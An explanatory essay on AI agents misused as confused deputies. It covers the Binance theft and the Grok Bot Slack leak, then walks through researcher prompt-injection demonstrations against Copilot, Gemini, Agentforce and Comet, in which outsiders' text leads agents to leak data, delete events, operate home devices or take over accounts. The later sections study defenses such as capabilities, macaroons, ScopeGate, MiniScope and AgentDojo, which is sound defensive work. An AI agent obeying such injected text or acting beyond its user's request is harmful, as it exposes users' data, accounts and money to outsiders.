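On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It is the largest theft in which an AI tool played a part, and also the one with the least information about the tool. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's report on how the hackers did it.

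In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer that included a coding test, which infected his computer. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. They then moved on to other currencies.

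The AI tool helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to the systems of two others. The published chronology does not establish whether the tool had its own access to those systems or used the engineer's. It also does not establish whether the attackers gave the tool direct commands or influenced it through text it read. Without those facts, nobody can say which check was missing. It would also be wrong to attribute the whole $6.3 billion to the tool, because the attackers made the final transfers with stolen credentials.

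Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, later suggested that the theft might be connected to overly broad access rights granted when the company introduced its internal AI tools. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), which reports her statement, adds that the final technical cause had not yet been established. If she is right, the theft was a very large failure of least authority. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considered the victim's own AI tool the only new element in the attack.

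By 3 November, others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, and Binance had promised to cover its customers' losses. Binance also rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

### Leaks between agents

Agents can also expose data because of how a company has set them up. In October 2026, a product called Grok Bot revealed chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer.

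Agents are isolated only if they cannot reach each other's data. Giving two agents different names and tasks does not isolate them if they keep their files on the same machine. In Mac's case, nothing separated his finances from his colleagues' conversations, and he lost privacy rather than money.

Tangermann cites a March report by The Information that an in-house agent at Meta had exposed sensitive user data to people who weren't authorized to see it.

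### What researchers demonstrated on office suites

The best-known attacks on office assistants are demonstrations by researchers, who reported them to the companies and published after a full or partial fix. They show that an outsider could have used an agent's authority, but not that anyone did.

In June 2025, the security research group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the email, files and chats they can access. To exploit the vulnerability, an outsider only had to email an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve that email, the text could lead Copilot to write an answer that included internal data and also sent that data outside the company. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything.

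Copilot was allowed to read both the email and the internal files, and it was answering a genuine question. Nothing stopped the outsider's text from influencing what it did with the files. Aim Labs called this a "scope violation", meaning that untrusted text from outside an organization had caused the model to use privileged data from inside it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

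*Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, examined Google's assistant, Gemini, which reads calendar invitations, including those from strangers, when a user asks about the day's events. The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios in which an outsider's text caused Gemini to use the user's authority over other services. In some, Gemini deleted calendar events or exposed email. In others, it operated devices in the user's home, including a boiler and the windows.

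Nothing checked whether the user had asked for the action. A question about Tuesday's meetings gives no reason to open a window, but Gemini could access the calendar and control devices in the house, and the conversation was with the right user. The researchers classed 73 percent of the threats they analyzed as high or critical risks. After Google introduced new protections, they lowered their assessment to between very low and medium. These ratings combine judgments of likelihood and harm, so the 73 percent is not a success rate for attacks.

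Google's repairs did not stop all attacks through calendar invitations. In January 2026, the security company Miggo reported that an invitation could lead Gemini to write summaries of a user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the sender could read in some configurations. Google fixed that problem too. This attack used only authority over the calendar, so separating the calendar from the user's other services would not have prevented it.

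In September 2025, another company, Noma Security, described a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents that work with customer records. Many companies have a website form for people interested in their products, and visitors' answers go into Salesforce. When an employee asked the agent to deal with one of these inquiries, the visitor's text could lead it to collect other customers' records and send them out.

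Salesforce limited where data could go with an allowlist of web domains that its pages could contact. One domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5. Because the domain was still on the list, the software let the data through to its new owner. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing earlier checks applies here, since the domain kept its name when its owner changed. Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output.

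### What researchers demonstrated in browsers

Ordinary browsers protect people from a similar danger with the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data on another. If Ana has a discussion forum and her bank open side by side, the forum's code cannot read her balance. A browser agent can get around this separation without breaking the policy, because it reads both sites as Ana would, in her signed-in sessions, and no code crosses from one site to the other.

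In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave showed that an outsider could use Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, to take over a user's Perplexity account. They asked Comet's agent to summarize a public discussion that contained a comment from the outsider. The comment led the agent to look up the user's email address, read a one-time login code in the user's inbox and post both where the outsider could see them. Brave reported that Perplexity's first fix was incomplete.

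A second proof of identity protected some Instagram users because the assistant could not obtain it. In the demonstration, Comet's agent could read the inbox where the code arrived, so the extra step gave no protection. A user who connects an agent to email may therefore weaken every account that sends login codes there, including accounts the agent isn't connected to.

### The wrong question, answered correctly

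Six of these cases have records detailed enough to compare what the software could correctly establish with what nobody had built it to check.

| Case | What the software could establish | What it failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | The request named an existing account | Did this email address belong to the account? |
| Bankr | The order came from Grok's X account | Who had chosen the payment? |
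| Copilot | The employee could read these files | Could an outsider's email influence where their contents went? |
| Gemini | The user had connected these services | Had the user asked for this action? |
| Agentforce | The destination was on the list | Who owned the destination now? |
| Comet | The user was signed in to both sites | Could text on one site start an action on the other? |

In each of these cases, a value or an instruction came from someone who had no right to decide it, and the software had no rule for that situation. Stronger passwords or more reliable sign-ins for the agents would have made little difference, because the agents were the ones they appeared to be and had the permissions that the records showed.

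The cases differ in how much the model contributed. By Meta's account, the Instagram failure required no model error, and a single comparison in ordinary code would have prevented it. In the Copilot, Gemini and Comet demonstrations, the model treated an outsider's text as an instruction, and the surrounding software had no reliable record of who had prompted the action. Bankr falls between the two, because a harmless reply from one bot can serve as a command to another. The Instagram failure had the most victims, but a count of prompt injections alone would leave it out.

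### Why the cases give no rate

Publicized cases cannot show how often agents with platform authority cause harm, because they became public for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. Anyone can see Bankr's orders on X and its transfers on the blockchain. State breach laws led Meta to file its notices, and the defaced accounts were famous. If an agent paid a false electricity bill of $84.20, Ana might never notice, and no journalist would write about it.

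Incident databases have the same selection effect. The OECD's monitor, for example, collects its cases automatically from news reports. AI wrote the summary in its entry on the Bankr theft, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*. The AI Incident Database's entry on the same theft relies on two articles, one from an entertainment site and one from a company that tests AI systems. Both databases are useful for finding cases, but a rise in their totals could reflect more harm, more agents or more press interest.

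We also can't calculate a failure rate, because neither of Meta's state filings gives the number of password resets that the assistant handled. The 20,225 affected accounts would be about 0.2 percent of the total if it handled 10 million resets, and about 10 percent if it handled 200,000. Demonstrations don't provide a rate either, because researchers look for attacks that work and publish the ones they find. Fourteen successful scenarios against Gemini don't show how many strangers have tried the same thing, or how often they succeeded.

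Even a complete count of the losses would predict future ones poorly, because the losses were not independent. One missing comparison exposed every Instagram account without a second factor. The number of victims depended mostly on how many people learned of the flaw before Meta did.

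## What does the object-capability model offer against a confused deputy?

In the attacks on Instagram and Bankr, an outsider chose an email address or a payee, and a program acted on that choice with its own authority. In the object-capability model, the whole system is built from Hardy's capabilities, which are references that include the right to use what they refer to. A program can't access something just by knowing its name, so an outsider gains nothing by supplying a name.

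*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) describes capabilities as part of a design for computers that run many people's programs at once. Every computation has a capability list, or C-list. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not write to it. To use an object, a program gives the entry's position in its own list. If entry 3 points to a payroll file, the program can reach the file by giving the number 3. Another program that learns the number can't use it to reach the file, because entry 3 in its own list points to something else.

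### Hardy's compiler, repaired

In a capability system, Tymshare's staff would have given the compiler a capability to the statistics file when they installed it. A customer who wanted debugging output would have passed in a capability to another file. The compiler would have written statistics with the first capability and debugging output with the second, without handling file names. The customer who had learned the name (SYSX)BILL could have done nothing with it, because neither the customer nor the compiler would have had a capability to the billing file.

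In an object-capability system, anything that designates an object also conveys the right to use it. The old system had one mechanism for telling the compiler which file to write and another for authorizing it to write there, which Hardy saw as a sign of poor design. The customer could therefore supply the name while the compiler supplied the right. Miller and colleagues argue that every system of access lists has the same gap. An access list is kept with a file or other resource and records who may use it. Because the rights stay with the resource, a program has to identify the resource some other way, usually by name, and the system then decides whether to allow the access.

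Hardy's capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, although he had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage. They were smaller because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes suffered the disadvantages of both. An all-in-one platform that added capabilities to its existing accounts and access tokens would be such a system.

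### The only ways to obtain a reference

Capabilities protect nothing if programs can easily pick up new ones. Miller models a system as a collection of objects, each consisting of some code and the references it holds. Objects can affect each other only by sending messages along those references. If Bob and Carol are two such objects, Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol in four ways:

1. Initial conditions: Bob already has the reference when the system starts.
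2. Creation: Bob creates Carol, and at that moment no other object has a reference to her.
3. Endowment: Alice, who has a reference to Carol, creates Bob and gives him a copy of it from the start.
4. Introduction: Alice, who has references to both Bob and Carol, sends Bob a message that contains her reference to Carol.

Miller's rule is that "only connectivity begets connectivity". An object can pass on only the references it has, and only to objects it can reach. Two groups of objects with no references between them, and no third party that can reach both, will therefore stay separate forever.

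Ana's platform could follow the same rules. Its payment software has a reference to her wallet from the start, and can create a payment object and endow a new agent with that object. A stranger's message may reach the agent, but the stranger has no reference to the wallet to include in it, and writing the word "wallet" doesn't give the agent one.

These rules hold only if the programming language or operating system blocks every other way to get a reference. Programs must be unable to invent references, read another object's private data, or leave references in shared variables for others to find. C++ doesn't meet these conditions because a program can turn an ordinary integer into a pointer, which amounts to guessing a reference. An agent has the equivalent weakness if one of its tools can open anything by name, as an unrestricted command line can. A single tool of that kind restores ambient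 authority, however carefully the designers have limited the others.

### Ana's bill as a capability

An ordinary payment tool lets the model supply both the payee and the amount:

```
pay(payee, amount):
    wallet.transfer(payee, amount)
```

To pay one bill, Ana's agent needs much less. Software outside the model can make a capability for that bill alone:

```
makeBillPayment(wallet, payee, amount, deadline):
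    used = false
    payBill():
        if used or now() > deadline:
            refuse
        used = true
        wallet.transfer(payee, amount)
    return payBill

payBill = makeBillPayment(wallet, electricityCompany, 84.20, midnight)
startAgent(tools = [payBill])
```

The new tool, `payBill`, takes no arguments. It stores the payee, amount, deadline and wallet reference internally, where the model cannot change them. The agent receives `payBill` but never the wallet. Making a weaker capability from a stronger one in this way is called attenuation. The code marks the payment as used before it sends the money, so a failed transfer leaves Ana with an unpaid bill instead of a double payment. A real wallet would also have to stop two simultaneous calls from both passing the check.

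Suppose the model obeys every instruction in a stranger's message, and the wallet has enough money in it.

| What the injected text asks for | Open `pay` tool | `payBill` |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a stranger $84.20 | Pays | Impossible to express |
| Pay the electricity company $8,420 | Pays | Impossible to express |
| Pay the bill a second time | Pays | Refuses |
| Pay the bill next week | Pays | Refuses |
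| Pay the bill immediately | Pays | Pays |
| Leave the bill unpaid | Does not pay | Does not pay |

The tool call has no field for a payee or an amount, so the model cannot use it to pay the stranger or change the sum, and no check that might contain a bug is needed to stop it. The model can still request late or repeated payments, which only the two conditions in the code prevent. An attacker in full control of the model could decide only whether the electricity company gets its $84.20, and at what time before midnight. This limit holds however often the model obeys injected text.

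The same design would have stopped the Instagram takeovers. If the assistant's only tool had been a capability to send a reset link to the address on file, attackers could not have supplied their own address, and security would not have depended on programmers remembering to check it.

Semgrep proposes capabilities of this kind for agents in general. In its example, an agent summarizing quarterly reports gets a token that lets it read one folder for five minutes, so if a report contains an instruction to delete all files, the server rejects the delete call. The proposal is a specification with an illustration. It is evidence that the idea fits agents' software, but it doesn't show how well the idea works in use.

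### Making the choice the grant

The pseudocode begins after someone has chosen the payee and the amount. If the model could call `makeBillPayment` with any values, it would again have an open payment tool, despite the extra steps. The payee and amount have to come from a source that a stranger's text does not control.

Capability designers solve this problem for files with a powerbox. On an ordinary desktop, a spreadsheet program shows the user an "Open" dialog, but it could open any of the user's files without asking. A powerbox moves the dialog into trusted software outside the program. When the user picks a file, the program receives a capability to that file only. Picking the file grants the access, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate security question.

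Miller describes two systems that work this way. CapDesk is a desktop for programs written in a capability language. Polaris handles existing programs such as Excel by running each in its own user account, which starts with little authority. Double-clicking a spreadsheet gives Excel's account the right to edit that spreadsheet. According to Miller, Polaris users regularly ran Excel with macros enabled. Macros are small programs inside documents, and many people turn them off because a malicious one can normally use all of the user's authority.

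A powerbox for payments could split Ana's errand into two parts. An agent with no access to her wallet searches her messages and proposes a bill. The platform's picker, which the model cannot alter, then shows her the payee, the amount and the due date. When she selects the bill, the picker creates `payBill`.

A powerbox fails more safely than an ordinary confirmation screen, though the two may look alike. A confirmation screen interrupts an agent that already has authority to pay, so the money goes out if a bug skips the screen. With a powerbox, the agent has no such authority until Ana makes her choice, so a bug that skips the picker leaves the bill unpaid.

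The picker needs authority over the whole wallet, so a flaw in it could expose all of Ana's money. Miller concedes the same about CapDesk, which must hold all of its user's authority to divide it among programs. A payment powerbox also leaves the agent with less to do, because a few lines of ordinary code could pay the bill once Ana has chosen it. The agent is still useful for finding the bill, and it could hold `payBill` until her salary arrives that evening.

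### Taking authority back

`payBill` expires at midnight, but an agent that manages Ana's calendar needs lasting access, which she may later want to withdraw. She cannot withdraw a bare reference, because it gives its holder complete and permanent access. The usual solution, which David Redell described in 1974, is to give the holder a forwarding object, or caretaker, instead:

```
makeCaretaker(target):
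    enabled = true
    forward(message):
        if enabled: return target(message)
        else: refuse
    disable():
        enabled = false
    return forward, disable
```

The platform gives `forward` to the agent and keeps `disable`. When Ana withdraws access, the agent still has its reference to the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer passes anything on. If the agent has shared the reference with a helper, the helper loses access at the same moment.

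A caretaker, which is a forwarder that can be disabled, can leak direct references to the objects behind it. Suppose the agent uses one to reach Ana's message archive and asks for a message from her sister. If the archive returns a reference to the message itself, that reference bypasses the caretaker and still works after Ana disables the caretaker. A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that crosses it, in either direction, in a separate forwarder, and a single switch disables all of these forwarders.

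Even a membrane lets plain data through unwrapped, because nobody can revoke knowledge. Once the agent has read the sister's messages, disabling its access stops it from fetching more but doesn't remove the text it already has.

Revocation is also less certain when the objects are on different machines. If Ana's phone ran the forwarder for her calendar, every request would have to pass through the phone. If the calendar company's server ran the forwarder, a broken connection could prevent her from disabling it, and the agent would keep its access. An expiry date is safer in this respect because access ends even if no message gets through.

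### Macaroons

Within one machine, the operating system or programming language can prevent anyone from forging a reference. A capability sent between companies over the internet has to travel as a string of bits, so preventing forgery requires cryptography. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents an access token designed for this purpose. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

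The design relies on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and produces a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, and the code does not reveal the key. To issue a macaroon, Ana's wallet service chooses a secret root key k and an identifier, and calculates an initial signature:

s(0) = HMAC(k, identifier)

Each new caveat then uses the previous signature as its key:

s(i+1) = HMAC(s(i), caveat)

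A macaroon for Ana's bill would need three caveats:

s(1) = HMAC(s(0), "payee = electricity company")

s(2) = HMAC(s(1), "amount = 84.20")

s(3) = HMAC(s(2), "time < midnight")

The finished macaroon contains the identifier, the three caveats in readable form, and s(3), but not the earlier signatures. When somebody presents it with a payment request, the wallet service recalculates the chain from k and pays only if the result equals s(3) and the request satisfies every caveat.

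A holder can narrow this macaroon because anyone with s(3) can calculate s(4). An agent that passes the job to a helper could add "time < 9 p.m." and send the helper the narrowed macaroon.

The holder cannot widen the macaroon's authority. To remove the midnight caveat, the holder would need s(2), the HMAC key used to calculate s(3), which cannot be recovered from s(3). The holder could calculate s(2) only from s(1), s(1) only from s(0), and s(0) only from k, which never leaves the wallet service. Changing "84.20" to "8,420" would change s(2) and s(3), and the holder lacks the s(1) needed to recalculate them. Adding a looser caveat such as "amount < 10,000" would not help, because the request must still satisfy the old one.

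Adding caveats to a macaroon leaves the wider original valid, so the platform has to add them before it gives the macaroon to the agent. The three caveats do not limit the agent to one payment, because it can present the same macaroon twice, so the wallet service has to record that it has paid. It could keep the root key in a database under the macaroon's identifier and delete the entry after the payment, which would make every copy invalid. Birgisson and colleagues describe this kind of deletion as a simple way to revoke a macaroon.

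A caveat can also require proof from a third party, such as an approval from Ana's phone. Whoever adds this caveat chooses a new key and includes two encrypted copies of it, one for the phone and one for the wallet service. If Ana approves, the phone uses the key to sign a second macaroon, which can expire within seconds. The wallet service, which needs no prior arrangement with the phone, decrypts its own copy of the key and checks the signature.

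Macaroons are fast to compute. In tests by Birgisson and colleagues, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while one RSA signature, the common public-key alternative, took 458, about 160 times as long. The tradeoff is that only the issuing service can verify a macaroon, because verification requires the root key, and anyone with that key could also make new macaroons. A shop could not check for itself that Ana's agent was able to pay.

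López-Alt (2013) formally defined the security of macaroons and studied several constructions in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. Her proofs also showed that the encryption in third-party caveats must detect tampering as well as hide the key. The obstacles to wider use are more practical. In slides on using macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) gave the lack of a standard as a reason to avoid them.

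### How an agent with capabilities can still be confused

In Hardy's repaired compiler, a programmer would have specified in code which of its two capabilities to use for statistics. An agent with several capabilities chooses among them by reading prose, some of it written by strangers. Suppose Ana's agent has `payBill` for $84.20 and `payRent` for $1,450, and she has told it to hold the rent until her landlord repairs the heating. Text in the electricity bill could lead the model to call `payRent` before the repair. The agent would then be a confused deputy, even though Ana granted it both capabilities.

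Miller and colleagues acknowledge this danger in conventional programs, comparing a careless program to a person who tries every key on a ring until one opens the door. They write that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confusion, but that a program must still keep track of what each capability is for. Conventional programs can do this with variable names, whereas a language model does it by interpreting text, and prompt injection interferes with that interpretation.

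The capabilities still limit the damage. Even if the model followed every injected instruction, Ana's agent could pay out at most $1,534.20, all of it to payees she had chosen, whereas an agent with an open payment tool could empty the wallet. The platform could tighten the limit by starting a separate agent for each payment, so that an agent with only `payBill` could not make the rent payment.

A forged bill is harder to deal with. If a stranger sends Ana a convincing bill with a different account number and she selects it, the picker will create a capability to pay the stranger. The agent has not been confused, because it makes the payment Ana chose. Capabilities control who can act on what, but they don't help Ana judge who sent the bill. They do limit her loss to one payment of the amount she saw. The picker could also warn her that she has never paid this account before, but a payment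 system without capabilities could do the same. A signed payment mandate, discussed later, would record her consent to the mistaken payment.

Capabilities also do little to control what an agent writes. A mail capability could restrict Ana's agent to one message to the grocery shop, but the message could still contain her sister's diagnosis if the agent had read it. Miller considered the email client the worst case among programs that people regularly use, because even the least authority it needs is a dangerous combination. He proposed dividing the client into modules and giving each one only the authority it needs, so that a mathematics library, for instance, could not read the address book. An agent is harder to divide this way when one model both reads the incoming text and writes the outgoing text. Labels that track where data came from, which a later section covers, are meant to address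 this problem.

### The dispute with access lists

Capabilities have had determined critics for decades. Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, told a mailing list that the USENIX Security conference had rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*, and invited readers to discuss "our failure to convince". Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog that favors capabilities, attributed some of the resistance to academic tribalism and engineers' wariness of novelty. That may be true, but the critics also raised technical objections that a platform would have to answer if it adopted capabilities for its agents.

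Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and C-lists differ in how rights change, although many people learn that the two are equivalent. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, an access list is a column and a C-list is a row, so both seem to contain the same information, but the table shows only one moment. Someone has to keep an access list up to date, so in practice the lists name long-lasting accounts instead of individual runs of a program. An access list for Ana's wallet could easily include "Ana's agent", but adding "the agent that started at 6 p.m. to pay the electricity bill" and removing it an hour later would be much more awkward. Capability systems routinely give each running program its own rights.

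Chander, Dean and Mitchell, quoted by Miller and colleagues, wrote in 2001 that revocation was "infeasible" when capabilities are unforgeable references. The caretaker is a counterexample. Miller and Shapiro explain that such proofs considered only the arrangement of access rights and ignored what objects such as forwarders do with the messages they receive. Some early designs also had revocation built in. *Early Capability Architectures* lists an "ungrant" operation in Dennis and Van Horn's system that deleted a capability from a subordinate process's C-list.

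Jerry Leichter, writing on a cryptography mailing list in 2015, praised the paper by Miller and colleagues but thought it "cheats a bit" by answering complaints about capabilities with extensions to the model. This is a little unfair in the case of the caretaker, which is an ordinary object and requires no extension. Still, his complaint points to a practical difference. The owner of a file can remove a name from an access list at any time, while a programmer who wants to revoke a capability must have planned for that before handing it out.

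In 1984, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed auditing access by giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use a given object. Miller objects that if Alice follows good security practice by giving Bob a forwarder to Carol, Bob will be missing from Carol's list even though he can reach her.

Access lists also fail to show indirect access. The stranger, for example, was not in the record for Ana's wallet. But they make it easier to see who has direct access, because that takes only one list, whereas a capability system would have to search every program's C-list or keep a log of the capabilities it creates. A payment platform should keep that log anyway, which is easy if one piece of software creates every `payBill`.

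A confined program cannot leak what its user gives it. Miller's example is a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the customer distrusts. The customer can safely enter financial data because no wires come out of the calculator. In an object-capability system, references take the place of wires, so a customer can confine a program by creating it with no reference to the outside.

Critics argued that capability systems could not stop a program from gaining access it was meant to be denied. In 1984, William Boebert imagined a secret program that may read a public file but must not write to it, in case it copies secrets there. A public program has a capability to write to the file and stores a copy of that capability in it. The secret program reads the file, obtains the capability, and can now write secrets where anyone can see them.

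Miller and colleagues answer that Boebert's attack works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. Most capability systems keep the two apart, so the secret program could read the file's data but not take a capability from it. They also point out that Karger, another critic they quote, had acknowledged that KeyKOS, built by Hardy's company, achieved confinement. They concede that the attack succeeds where capabilities are just strings of bits, unless the designers add further protection.

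This concession matters for agents because macaroons and OAuth tokens are strings of bits. If the software puts a token into the text that a model reads, injected text could lead the model to copy the token into an email, and the recipient could use it unless a caveat tied it to Ana's device. The software can avoid this by withholding the token and showing the model only a label such as "payment 3". The label, like a position in Dennis and Van Horn's C-list, is useless to anyone without the list it refers to.

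## Can an agent's permissions be cut to fit each task?

The `payBill` capability let Ana's agent make one payment of $84.20 and nothing else. Most agents have tools more like the open `pay(payee, amount)`, and much recent research keeps those tools and adds limits around them. One such limit is tool exposure, the choice of which tools a model may call. Another is per-call authorization, in which a system outside the model checks each tool call and its argument values before the call runs.

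If Ana asks for a restaurant recommendation, the platform can withhold the payment tool so that injected text can't cause a payment. When she asks the agent to pay a bill, it needs the tool, so the platform can't control whom it pays by withholding the tool. Tools usually come with a schema, which describes the form their arguments must take. A schema can reject "eighty-four" as an amount, but it can't reject a stranger's account number, which has the same form as the electricity company's.

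### What three toolkits leave to the developer

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), the independent researcher David Mellafe Zuvic examined whether common toolkits for building agents include per-call authorization. "Capability gating" is his term for tool exposure. He read specific versions of the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. In each, he followed a tool call from the model's output to the tool and looked for a check that would block the call if any argument value was wrong.

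LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether a particular call fits the task. LangChain looks up the tool by name, generally validates the form of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value doesn't stop it. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and passes it whatever arguments the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit lets developers list the permitted actions and use a restricted key. Within those limits, it forwards the model's choice of amount, currency and customer.

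Mellafe Zuvic reported these as documented design choices that leave the check to the developer, not as vulnerabilities. He tested no live service, and Stripe's own servers may apply checks that aren't in the public code. The toolkits' makers also have a reasonable excuse, since they write general-purpose libraries and can't know which electricity company Ana uses. But they could block a payment tool from running until the developer supplies a rule about payees.

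### A policy written by hand

Mellafe Zuvic also built a check of this kind, called ScopeGate. The company that runs the agent writes a policy in advance, and ordinary code checks every tool call against it. Suppose the policy for Ana's agent lists her electricity company as the only payee and caps each payment at $100. The agent then proposes one payment to the electricity company and, after reading a stranger's message, another of the same amount to the stranger.

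| Stage | Question | $84.20 to the electricity company | $84.20 to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the policy list this tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Authorization | Is the payee on the list? | Yes | No |
| Money ceiling | Is the amount a real number from 0 to 100? | Yes | Not reached |
| Idempotency | Has trusted software supplied a key for this payment? | Yes | Not reached |
| Default deny | Did the call pass every stage without an error? | Allowed | Refused |

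An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request. ScopeGate checks only that a key is present, so the payment service still has to reject repeated keys. The ceiling would also allow a mistaken payment of $99 to the electricity company. The policy could list 84.20 as the only permitted amount, but then somebody would have to know the amount before writing the policy.

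ScopeGate's protection depends on keeping the model's output out of the policy. Mellafe Zuvic rules out even indirect use, because text that can corrupt a payment could also corrupt the list of payees. The platform could safely use the payees Ana has saved herself. But if she has just moved house and has never paid this company, ScopeGate will block payment of its genuine bill until she or the platform adds the company to the list.

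ScopeGate blocked all 48 calls in a fixed set designed to get past the policy. Mellafe Zuvic then gave a model 40 tries, telling it after each refusal why ScopeGate had refused. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, all of which failed. Of the other tries, nine were malformed and two were legitimate calls. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. The fixed set had earlier exposed a mistake in a prototype, which refused amounts above the ceiling but did not check that the amount was a real number.

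These are good results for the code, but they are little evidence of how ScopeGate would work on a platform. One person built the control, wrote the tests and ran them with simulated payments. The tests also included only ten legitimate calls, and a check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about one time in 18. Most importantly, the tests started with a correct policy, so they show that ScopeGate follows its policy, but not whether a company can write one that fits the errands of millions of people.

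The check would often be needed. Mellafe Zuvic reports a separate test of 27 models, in which injected text presented an unauthorized action as necessary for the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, the kind companies might choose for large numbers of routine requests, attempted the action in 60.3 percent of trials on average, compared with 18.9 percent for the 15 flagship models.

### Permissions taken from a service's own scopes

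One way to avoid writing policies by hand is to reuse distinctions that services have already drawn. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with OAuth scopes. The system reads a service's public documentation to find which operations each scope permits, then places scope A below scope B in a hierarchy if B permits everything that A permits.

The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. With x(v) equal to 1 if it chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, it solves:

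minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), such that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call

By default, MiniScope scores each scope by the number of operations it permits. Suppose a mail service has a "read" scope for listing and opening messages, a "send" scope for sending them, and a "full" scope that permits all of these plus deletion. An agent that plans to open a message and answer it could use "read" and "send", which score 2 + 1 = 3, or "full", which scores 4. MiniScope selects the pair because its score is lower. It asks the user to approve these scopes once, for the session or permanently, and checks every later call against what the user approved. If the opened message leads the agent to plan a deletion, the user sees a new request for broader access.

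MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and makes tasks take only 1 to 6 percent longer. Zhu and colleagues also used it to compare the access that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with what their advertised functions needed, and found that six connectors requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, advertised only reading mail but requested scopes that permitted 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail, when 32 would have been enough.

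The smallest set of scopes isn't always the safest, though. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether more than one set can tie for smallest. Suppose one scope permits opening and deleting messages, and another permits opening and forwarding them. Each permits two actions, so they tie, and either would do for an agent that only needs to open a message. Ana might care a great deal which one the agent gets, since deletion could lose her messages and forwarding could expose them.

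MiniScope also can't distinguish two uses of the same scope, such as payments to different payees. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change only a call's arguments. They chose broad permissions because they expected users to tire of approving narrow ones. In a simulated three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

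Permanent approvals reduce this burden but can grant more access than the user intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a user who permanently allows a file-search tool while working in a sales folder. The same approval later lets the tool search the user's whole home directory, because the software records which tool the user approved but not for which folder.

Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, delay and user effort, but not how many attacks MiniScope stops. For that, most researchers use a shared benchmark.

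### How AgentDojo measures attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates services in which an agent works for a user while an attacker tries to redirect it. The four settings are an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. The original version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same setting. Banking has 16 tasks and 9 goals, making 144 pairs, and the four settings together have 629. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

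For each pair, AgentDojo places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email or a transaction record. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether the money moved or the message went out in the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because the injected text might fool it too.

The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The attack success rate means little without the other two measures, because an agent that does nothing has a rate of zero. In the original tests, weaker models were often harder to attack because they failed at the attacker's task just as they failed at the user's.

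Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating their attacks as a fixed benchmark. A developer can easily build a defense that stops any particular set of attacks, so a fair test needs attackers who know the defense and adapt to it.

### Policies written by a model

A language model can write a policy for each task, so people wouldn't have to predict every task in advance. ToolFence and Progent both work this way, but they differ in how much the policy-writing model reads.

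*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) builds an authorization blueprint from only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. The blueprint lists the permitted calls, with a rule for each argument. A rule may require the argument to match a value in the user's request, or to come from a particular field in a particular tool's output. Only arguments that don't affect security can take any value. Each entry also limits how many times the agent may use it.

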